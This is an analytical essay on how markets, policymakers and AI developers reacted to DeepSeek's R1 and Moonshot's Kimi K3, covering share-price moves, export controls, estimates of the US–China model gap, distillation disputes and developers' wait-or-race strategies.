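Investors took a week to react. On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell by 17%. Its market value dropped by about $589 billion, the largest one-day loss in stock market history according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026).

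The delay is hard to explain as a simple reaction to new information, because V3's training cost had been public for a month and R1's prices for a week. Taboga points out that share prices moved after the first figures on the app's popularity and the first outside analyses had circulated. Popularity alone should have been good news for a company that sells chips, so investors were probably reacting late to the costs. Some may have had no view about AI and sold because they expected others to sell.

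Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, measured the change in share prices between the close on Friday 24 January and the close on Monday. Unlike a standard event study, this doesn't subtract the return each share would normally have had given the whole market's movement. Taboga warns against treating the figures as the effect of R1, since many companies were also reporting their earnings. But shares worldwide fell by only 0.9%, so a general decline can't explain Nvidia's 17% fall.

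The differences across companies, more than the total loss, suggest that investors expected AI to need fewer chips, which would hurt Nvidia but save its customers money. Semiconductor shares fell by 12% worldwide. Microsoft fell by 2.1% and Alphabet, Google's parent company, by 4.2%, while Amazon barely moved and Meta rose by 1.9%. If investors had mainly feared that DeepSeek would take customers from American AI companies, the companies that sell AI should have lost more than their chip suppliers.

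Even so, a share price doesn't show what investors believed, because it combines the probability of an event with the damage it would do. Suppose investors had never considered that cheap training might reduce the demand for chips. If they thought this would halve Nvidia's value, a 17% fall implies they now gave it a 34% probability. If they thought it would wipe out that value, the same fall implies a 17% probability. The price also moves when investors change their minds about Nvidia's competitors or profit margins.

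Demand for chips didn't fall after DeepSeek's releases. Nvidia's revenue was $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 and $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for many developers' models, weekly use rose from about 0.5 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Amodei had called the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling, arguing that a company that finds a cheaper way to train models usually spends the savings on training better ones.

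### A Sputnik moment

Fintool's *One Year After DeepSeek's $600 Billion Nvidia Crash* (2026) reports that the American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". On the day the market fell, President Trump said that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry.

Andreessen's comparison with Sputnik is a good one, though perhaps not in the way he intended. American engineers knew before 1957 that a satellite was feasible and were building their own. The Soviet launch changed beliefs about who was ahead, and R1 did the same for AI. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes China's lag behind the United States as having shrunk from up to five years to only a few months. Anyone who had believed in a five-year lag had much more to learn from R1 than a competitor who had read the V3 report in December.

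Some governments soon restricted the use of DeepSeek. Australia barred it from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction in July. Members of the US Congress introduced a bill in June 2025 to bar federal agencies from using AI from foreign adversaries, but Congress had not passed it by August 2026.

In China the same event supported a more confident view than in the United States, where people saw a threat to the American lead. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why have American large models pulled ahead again?"), Qi (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur, recalls admiring how much DeepSeek had achieved with far less computing power than its American rivals. According to Qi, some people in the industry concluded that AI models were becoming a commodity, so the American lead would soon matter less and competition between the two countries would move to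 applications. Qi was writing almost two years later, after the optimism had faded, so this is a recollection rather than a record of opinion at the time.

### A breakthrough or the usual trend

Amodei mainly argued that V3's low cost was about what anyone should have expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months before he wrote the essay, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. V3 was somewhat worse than Sonnet, which by his count halved the expected cost, to about an eighth of Sonnet's.

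Amodei said only that Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. V3 was exactly on the trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million, but if Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only 5.4 times cheaper, a smaller improvement than the trend predicts.

Comparing V3 with Llama 3.1, which Meta had released five months earlier, gives a very different result. By the Stanford estimate, Llama cost 30 times as much to train. A fourfold annual decline would explain less than a twofold difference over five months, so by this comparison DeepSeek had found a much cheaper method.

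Most of the disagreement may come from this choice of comparison. Amodei knew what Anthropic had spent, while investors had only public estimates for other companies' models, so both could reason correctly and still disagree about how surprising V3 was. Amodei also had an interest in the answer because he ran a competing company and supported stricter chip export controls. Nobody outside Anthropic could check what Sonnet had cost.

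If DeepSeek had a method that others lacked, it should have stayed much cheaper than American developers for some time. If it was following a general trend, they should soon have caught up on price. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models cost more and performed worse than American ones. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, against GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

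DeepSeek's large price advantage of January 2025 had therefore mostly disappeared among models of similar ability, as Amodei predicted. He also predicted that American companies would close this gap through their own work rather than by copying DeepSeek. Prices don't show whether they did, because DeepSeek had published its methods and anyone could have used them.

Another of Amodei's predictions was less accurate. He thought several companies could produce good reasoning models only for a short time, until the necessary spending rose. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was still new, so a company could make large gains for as little as $1 million. Instead, the number of capable developers grew. In November 2025 CAISI described an increasing number of Chinese companies at the domestic frontier, and a year later Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*,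 counted dozens of strong Chinese developers. By December 2026, though, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were at the very top, so Amodei may have been wrong mainly about the timing.

Researchers may have learned more from R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek trained to reason by reinforcement learning without first giving it worked examples. The team behind the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, considered it much more important than R1. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a repost of Amodei's essay, asked whether the large laboratories had already known that this would work or whether Amodei was deliberately playing it down. Outsiders couldn't tell because those laboratories kept their methods secret, but if the laboratories did know, only outsiders learned something new from R1-Zero.

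### Whether export controls had failed

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* treats R1 as evidence that the policy failed, because DeepSeek came close to the best American models with the H800, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. In this view, the shortage of chips pressured Chinese developers into finding better algorithms.

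R1 is evidence of failure only if it was more likely to appear under export controls that failed than under ones that worked. Amodei argued that it wasn't. The H800 was legal to export until October 2023, so DeepSeek probably got its H800s before the ban. The controls were meant to matter later, when the best models would need millions of chips, and weren't designed to keep a few tens of thousands out of China. If Amodei is right, R1 should not have changed the opinions of people on either side of the dispute.

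Amodei also saw signs that the controls were working. According to unconfirmed reports, DeepSeek's 50,000 chips were a mixture of H800s, even more limited H20s and some H100s, which the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Amodei sensibly reasoned that without effective controls, DeepSeek would presumably have bought only the best chips.

Later evidence suggests that the controls restrict Chinese developers but also leak. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a US government commission on China, describes the country as "constrained to some extent". In written testimony to a US House committee, Chan put Chinese models several months or more behind and said that a shortage of computing power held back Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups. Chan attributed the shortage to both the export controls and a lack of capital, and the lack of capital would remain if the controls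 ended.

DeepSeek V4 shows how hard such evidence can be to interpret. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek adapted the model to run on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but that American officials believe it trained the model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. DeepSeek named its training chips in the V3 report but not in the V4 report. If the officials are right, companies can evade the export controls, but the smuggling would also suggest that the controls make Nvidia chips hard to buy and that Chinese chips are not as good.

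Comparing the gap between US and Chinese models before and after the export controls would help show the controls' effect, but Epoch AI's data on the gap starts in 2023, when the controls were already in force. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since then. Without the controls, the gap might have been two months or still seven, and we can't determine which from any DeepSeek release.

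### DeepSeek's later releases

If R1 had resolved investors' uncertainty, as a breakthrough does in the basic model, DeepSeek's later models should have moved markets much less.

DeepSeek's later releases apparently changed beliefs less. No study like Taboga's seems to exist for V3.1, V3.2 or V4. When another Chinese model upset markets in July 2026, analysts compared it to DeepSeek's release a year and a half earlier, calling it "another DeepSeek moment", in the words of The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment*. They would probably have chosen a more recent comparison if one of DeepSeek's later releases had caused a similar shock.

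This is a poor test of the theory, because those releases were also less impressive. In ten months DeepSeek's score on Epoch AI's index rose by five points, while the best American scores rose by more than twice as much. V4 didn't stand out even in China, where, according to CFR, two models from Moonshot and Zhipu performed about as well on most public benchmarks and cost less. Investors would have had little reason to react to such models even if R1 hadn't reduced their uncertainty.

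A better test would be a later release that was as surprising as R1, except on the questions R1 had already settled. Moonshot's Kimi K3 comes fairly close.

### Why Kimi K3 shook markets again

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and claimed that it performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, the most advanced model then widely available (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). Kimi K3 came third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This time investors reacted at once. Taboga compares the price changes over two trading days for Kimi K3 with those over one trading day for R1.

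| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor companies worldwide | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | not yet listed | −35.1% |

The American indices fell by almost the same amount after Kimi K3 as after R1, but the biggest loser was Zhipu rather than Nvidia. Zhipu is a Chinese developer whose GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring downloadable model until Kimi K3.

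Kimi K3 gave no new evidence that AI could be cheap. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, and Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens. Running the whole Artificial Analysis test suite cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol but almost four times as much as with xAI's Grok 4.5. An analyst quoted in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone, 2026) said that the model "doesn't really change anything" about the economics of computing, because running it well takes Nvidia equipment costing $4 million to $6 million a rack.

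Taboga concludes that R1 was news about how much computing AI needs, while Kimi K3 was news about how many companies can supply a model near the frontier. The falls in Zhipu's and MiniMax's share prices fit this conclusion well. Both companies sold models much like Moonshot's and had little other business. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models but have many other sources of income, and their shares hardly moved. It is hard to imagine Zhipu losing a third of its value if a university had announced the same result and never offered the model to anyone. Most of Zhipu's loss was therefore due to competition rather than information about AI.

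Zhipu's shares were also unusually volatile. They rose by as much as 40% on 22 June, according to The Standard, so some of July's fall may have been a correction. Goldman Sachs attributed the falls at Zhipu and MiniMax to worries about unstable prices and about how long any Chinese model could stay ahead of the others.

The wider decline is harder to attribute. The Next Web's *A Chinese open-source model just triggered another AI selloff* lists several other causes, including weak results from Netflix, the war with Iran and fears about interest rates, and Fortune (2026) noted that investors had already been selling chip shares. Estimates of the damage to American AI developers also differ widely. An analyst quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) thought that the estimated value of OpenAI and Anthropic had fallen by $314 billion. But futures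 on the two companies, which trade even though neither company is listed, fell by only 5.0% and 1.8% in Taboga's data. For falls of that size to total $314 billion, the companies would have to be worth more than $6 trillion together, so the two estimates probably use different prices or days.

R1 had already shown that a Chinese company could build a model near the frontier. One question it left open was whether a Chinese developer could draw level with the Americans despite having fewer chips. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought Kimi K3 had answered it, and wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the usual view that Chinese models were six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

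One success can permanently settle whether a project is feasible, but a developer's lead changes with every release. R1 could have removed all doubt that a Chinese developer was able to build a good reasoning model and still left investors unsure how far behind the next such model would be. Models in which players learn only about feasibility therefore give no reason to expect the shocks to stop.

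Within a few weeks, the case that China had caught up looked weaker. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On a test with 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs Chrome, it never ran arbitrary code, while the best models did so about 20 times. These results cover only one kind of ability, but investors who sold on 17 July had little evidence beyond Moonshot's claims and public benchmarks. A few days after the sell-off, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which scored higher than Kimi K3.

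Kimi K3 also reopened the argument about export controls. ChinaTechNews reported that it challenged the view that a lack of chips would hold China back, though nobody outside Moonshot seemed to know which chips it had used. Within days, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the capacity to serve them. A developer may therefore have enough chips to train an excellent model but too few to sell it widely. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American AI policy as at a crossroads.

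### How large the gap is now

By December 2026 the gap between US and Chinese models looked wide again. Qi reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 62 each. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked 12th with 47. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

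Part of this change is due to a revision of the index. In late October, Artificial Analysis added realistic software engineering tasks, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning problems and more questions that it keeps private. Qi notes that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world under the previous version.

Other estimates from 2026 are strikingly different.

| Source | Period | Gap |
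|---|---|---|
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
| UK AI Security Institute, cyber skills of downloadable models | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| China Daily | October 2026 | about 3% |
| Artificial Analysis | December 2026 | 28% (47 points against 65) |

The Bloomberg figure comes from ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The British figure comes from Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026). The October figure comes from *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state-owned newspaper.

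The percentage gap between two models depends almost entirely on the choice of test. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96% of the problems in one mathematics competition and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 99%, a relative gap of 3%. On a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, a relative gap of 44%. By CAISI's overall measure, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task on which V4 Pro had an even chance.

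A developer can also choose which benchmarks it reports. On the ones DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI fixed its own set of benchmarks before it saw the results, and on these V4 Pro was closest to GPT-5, which was eight months old. A competitor who relied on DeepSeek's report would therefore have estimated a lag of two months rather than eight.

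Measuring the lag in months is better, but the result still depends on the method of comparison. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one, so the lag has to be measured from the next model above it, the next one below it, or a line fitted through all of them. In the British institute's tests, V4 Pro scored between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so it was five months behind if compared with Claude Opus 4.5 and eight if compared with GPT-5.

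The lag in months also shrinks when American developers speed up, even if Chinese models get no closer in score. In December 2025 DeepSeek V3.2 was about nine points behind the best American model on Epoch AI's index, and it matched a score OpenAI had reached seven and a half months earlier. For 2026, Epoch AI reports that the best downloadable models, many of them Chinese, have been eight points behind the best closed ones on average, but only four months. The gap in points had hardly changed, but the leading models were improving by that much in about half the time.

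The gaps are largest on the tests that developers are least able to prepare for, such as CAISI's private ones and the new version of the Artificial Analysis index. A lag of eight or nine months on difficult work is therefore more believable than one of a few weeks. All of these figures compare publicly available models, so they leave out any that either side has trained but not released.

Estimates of the lag in months also leave out how much of the Chinese models' ability depends on American progress. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide that ability into a home-grown part, which comes from Chinese computing power, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through means such as smuggled chips and training on American models' outputs. If American developers slowed down, the home-grown part would keep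 improving, but the derived part would have less to draw on. An American developer therefore can't use the lag to work out how quickly its Chinese rivals would catch up if it paused.

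## Whether AI developers waited, copied or raced

A company that learns of a rival's success can wait for more results, drop out, copy what the rival did or speed up its own work. Outsiders can observe these actions more easily than the company's beliefs, but often can't tell what prompted them. For example, a company that launches a model two months after a rival does probably started work on it much earlier.

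### Launches and funding after ChatGPT

Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, just over two months after ChatGPT appeared, and Microsoft announced one for its Bing search engine the next day. Anthropic released Claude and Baidu released Ernie Bot in March, and Alibaba followed in April.

Much of the research behind these launches came before ChatGPT. Google already had LaMDA, and Baidu had been publishing language models under the name Ernie since 2019. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research. Microsoft's chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, which had finished training in August 2022. ChatGPT seems to have affected when these companies released a chatbot more than whether they could build one.

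The companies founded after ChatGPT's release are better evidence that it led to extra research. Moonshot and xAI started in March 2023 and DeepSeek in July. But DeepSeek was unusually well prepared, because the hedge fund behind it had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips in 2021.

Investors also spent heavily. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and had put in $13.75 billion by April 2025, according to NBC San Diego's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*. Fortune (2025) reported that American AI start-ups raised a record $97 billion in 2024. By then, investors had seen two years of improving models, so they weren't reacting to ChatGPT alone.

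### Spending after R1

Large American companies expanded their plans for data centres after R1's release. They could have cut them if R1 had convinced them that AI needed far less computing. The table gives the companies' capital spending in billions of dollars, as they reported it to investors.

| Company | Spent in 2024 | Plan for 2025, early in the year | Plan for 2025, in October |
|---|---|---|---|
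| Alphabet | 52.5 | 75 | 91–93 |
| Amazon | 83 | about 100 | about 125 |
| Meta | 39 | 60–65 | 70–72 |

The first spending plans are weak evidence of a reaction to R1. Meta announced its figure on 24 January 2025, four days after R1's release and before the market fell. Alphabet and Amazon announced theirs in early February, but companies settle budgets of that size over many months. Microsoft had said on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its current financial year. Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project involving OpenAI, became public the day after R1 came out, so it can't have been a response.

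The October figures are more informative because by then the companies had had nine months to scale back. We can be fairly sure that R1 didn't lead them to spend less. It is much harder to say whether it led them to spend more, since demand for AI was growing quickly anyway.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Aidan Gomez, the founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, each recommended the strategy his own company was already following. Altman responded to R1 by saying that more computing power mattered "more now than ever before" (Tangermann, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Going to Deliver a Beatdown on DeepSeek*). Gomez argued that the winners would be those who found efficient solutions, not those who spent the most.

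### What OpenAI changed

On the day of the market's fall, Altman also promised to "pull up some releases". BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* guessed that he meant o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had already unveiled. In December OpenAI had said it would release a smaller version, o3-mini, around the end of January and o3 shortly afterwards. It released o3-mini on 31 January and o3 only in April. OpenAI may have brought forward other products, but it released its main reasoning models no earlier than planned.

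Altman later said that OpenAI had declared a code red over DeepSeek, as it did over Google's Gemini 3 at the end of 2025. He described these code reds as fairly frequent and low-stakes.

OpenAI became more open. On 31 January Altman told Reddit users that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness and needed a different strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed, that changing the strategy wasn't its highest priority, and that he expected the company to keep a smaller lead than in previous years. A week later OpenAI began showing users more of o3-mini's reasoning, as DeepSeek had done with R1 from the start.

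In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first downloadable language models since GPT-2 in 2019. DeepSeek was probably one reason. Industry insiders who spoke to Fortune (2025) thought that OpenAI was also responding to business customers, who wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and that it found secrecy harder to justify as its lead shrank.

### How quickly others followed o1

Five other developers released reasoning models within six months of o1-preview, which came out on 12 September 2024.

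| Model | Developer | Released | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 2.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 3.2 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 17 February 2025 | 5.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 5.4 |

In its V3 report of 26 December, in an excerpt quoted by Willison, DeepSeek disclosed that it was already using its unreleased R1 models to train V3. The next day Altman wrote that it is relatively easy to copy something you know works, and extremely hard to do something new when you don't know whether it will work. He made a similar point in a later interview about why several developers' coding models had become good at around the same time. He thought one of many reasons was that people pursue a goal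 more vigorously once they know it is possible.

This is what the models predict after a breakthrough, but Altman had an interest in presenting OpenAI as the pioneer and others as imitators. Ten weeks is also a very short time to build a reasoning model from scratch, so DeepSeek had probably begun before it saw o1. And OpenAI had shown competitors which approach to try, as well as that it was feasible. It said that it had trained o1 by large-scale reinforcement learning, and that the model improved with more training and with more time to think.

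Rivals took much longer to match GPT-4. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, one of the first models to do so, came out about a year later, although GPT-4's release had left no doubt that such a model was feasible. A likely explanation is that GPT-4 required a very large training run, whereas developers could add reasoning to an existing model quite cheaply. Knowing that something works saves a company from exploring some dead ends, but the company still has to pay to build it.

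### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation reduces that cost too. A developer collects a strong "teacher" model's answers to a set of questions, discards the bad ones and trains a weaker "student" model to imitate the rest. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early example. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train an Alibaba model.

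In the basic model, a rival's breakthrough makes a company certain that the approach can work but leaves the company's own breakthrough rate unchanged. Distillation raises that rate because the follower gets part of the leader's work as well as the news of its success. The follower needs access to the leader's model but doesn't need to understand how the leader built it.

Reuters reports that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing. According to TechRadar, Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who analysed more than 60 Chinese papers, told Reuters that it is much harder to teach a model the reasoning behind an answer than the answer itself. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning partly for this reason. Nolan (2025) notes in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* that the step-by-step answers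 o1 did show could still have helped a rival.

It remains uncertain whether DeepSeek used o1 in this way. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said in January 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation but gave no details. In one informal test, V3 identified itself as GPT-4 five times out of eight. However, thezvi points out in *DeepSeek v3* that the internet is full of text in which an AI calls itself GPT-4, so a model could learn to do the same without distillation. DeepSeek said in September 2025 that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though its training data from the web may have included AI-written text.

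### How much distillation explains

American companies made more specific accusations in 2026. In February Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global (2026). In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of using roughly 25,000 such accounts.

The US government took up the accusation in September. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens from American models, often through intermediaries that hid who was sending the queries. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost was misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained this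 way.

The advisory is weak evidence about the original R1. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of them, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after R1, and o1 isn't on the list. DeepSeek may have used some of the eight for later updates, but GPT-5 and two of the Claude models came out in August 2025 or later, after the period the advisory gives. The list for Moonshot includes one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone may download and reuse.

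China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-owned Global Times. Chinese officials had been somewhat more accommodating in private talks in July. A US official told Reuters that they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai presents the dispute as a sign of American unease about Chinese progress, especially in open models.

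Opinion in the United States was also divided. Caixin Global reports that Nvidia published a letter in July, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised extraction. American developers also learn from Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers that build products on Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* adds that some Western laboratories use them as teacher models. But this doesn't involve fake accounts or broken terms of service when the Chinese developer has published the model for others to reuse.

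Nobody has published a comparison of the same Chinese model trained with and without American outputs, which would settle the dispute. The number of exchanges shows how hard a company tried to distil, but gives little indication of how much its model improved. Reuters quotes a US official who considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who call it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. They could both be right, since a developer might do most of the work of building a model itself and close the last few months of the gap through distillation.

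If distillation explains most of the catching up, Chinese models should fall behind when American companies block it. The advisory recommends that these companies watch for suspicious accounts and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already coordinate their defences through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The gap between American and Chinese models looked wider by December 2026, but a shortage of chips or faster American progress could also have caused that.

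### Microsoft's plan to come second

Microsoft is the clearest case of a developer that said it was waiting. In April 2025 its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, told CNBC that the company's strategy was to "play a very tight second", three to six months behind the best models. He said it was cheaper to let others go first and unnecessary to duplicate such expensive work, which is the same reason players free-ride in the basic model.

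However, Microsoft wasn't a typical free-rider, because it had paid for part of OpenAI's research and could use the results in its own products. Until October 2025, its agreement with OpenAI also prevented it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own, so it wasn't holding back entirely by choice. Suleyman was still praising the "enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier" a year later. Albergotti (2026), in *Microsoft doesn’t mind following the leader on AI*, suspected that Suleyman would rather have been leading.

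The earlier example of a two-stage race, with a starting belief of 50%, helps show when such a plan is worthwhile. In that example, a firm that waited for its rival's first success had to repeat the research at full cost, taking ten months on average. Suppose it can now copy the research faster. The table compares the value of its position, in millions of dollars, if it waits and then copies with the value if both firms race from the start and whichever falls behind copies the other.

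| Average time to copy | $100 million prize, wait | $100 million prize, race | $1 billion prize, wait | $1 billion prize, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 6.6 | 11.3 | 113 | 230 |
| 5 months | 10.3 | 11.4 | 155 | 230 |
| 1 month | 14.6 | 11.6 | 218 | 231 |

If copying takes only a month, waiting becomes better with the smaller prize, but racing is still better with the larger one because the research costs little compared with the value of a chance to lead. Developers facing the same technology can therefore reasonably choose differently if they disagree about the size of the prize. Suleyman emphasised how much capital the best models require, which makes waiting more attractive.

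Faster copying also makes leading less valuable. With a $1 billion prize, the leader's position after completing the research is worth $755 million if copying takes ten months and $544 million if it takes one month. This gives leading developers a strong reason to fight distillation even if they don't intend to slow down.

By June 2026 Microsoft was trying to catch up. *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) announced seven models developed in-house and a "superintelligence lab". Suleyman told Semafor that the models were level with the best ones of a few months earlier, which is about how far behind he had previously said Microsoft wanted to be. But he now insisted that Microsoft had the resources to catch the leaders, and he refused to let it distil other companies' models.

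### Who dropped out

In the basic model, a breakthrough never drives anybody out, but in a race it can if the prize is too small to keep a laggard going. A few AI companies stopped competing to build the best models after others had shown that it was possible. Inflection, an American start-up that Suleyman led, had offered a rival to ChatGPT, but it turned to serving businesses after he and many of his colleagues moved to Microsoft in 2024. The Chinese start-up 01.AI announced in early January 2025, before R1 came out, that it was giving up training the largest models, so R1 can only have reinforced that decision. It then built services on DeepSeek's models instead.

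These companies left because they could no longer expect to earn enough from the technology to justify the cost of keeping up, not because they had lost faith in it. Better-funded developers mostly stayed.

### Why followers still invest

Even if copying is cheaper than leading, followers may have reason to spend on their own research, because a company that relies on a rival's results needs the rival to keep providing them. Suleyman called it "absolutely mission-critical" for Microsoft to become self-sufficient in the long term, even while recommending second place. OpenAI was by then both Microsoft's supplier and its competitor. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 similarly warned that developers who depend too heavily on distillation could neglect original research and have to wait for others' breakthroughs.

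A follower also needs skilled researchers and plenty of chips to copy quickly and then serve its customers. If it hopes to overtake the leader, it can't rely on imitation alone. According to csloh in *RELATED VIEWINGS*, Chinese technology leaders at a meeting in early 2025 thought OpenAI's planned spending made sense because exploring the next generation of models takes the most resources.

A developer with the second-best model can also earn good money if customers don't need the best one. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist interviewed by DW, argued after Kimi K3's release that for 98% of customers a 1% or 2% difference isn't worth paying ten to twenty times more. That overstates the saving compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, since Kimi K3 cost only 29% less on the Artificial Analysis tests.

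Chinese developers may partly have different goals from their American rivals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes them as pursuing other kinds of progress because of the constraints on their industry and the government's priorities. Reuters found that Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough to use throughout manufacturing. A company that wants to sell small, inexpensive models to factories loses little when an American laboratory builds a better large model, and it can distil that model to improve its own. The basic model of shared information fits such a company better than a race model does.

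Several leading Chinese developers say they are pursuing artificial general intelligence, as their American rivals are. DeepSeek's founder has described it as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive called it his company's main objective in February 2025. That month Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing and AI over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten. Alphabet, by comparison, planned to spend more than $90 billion in 2025 alone.
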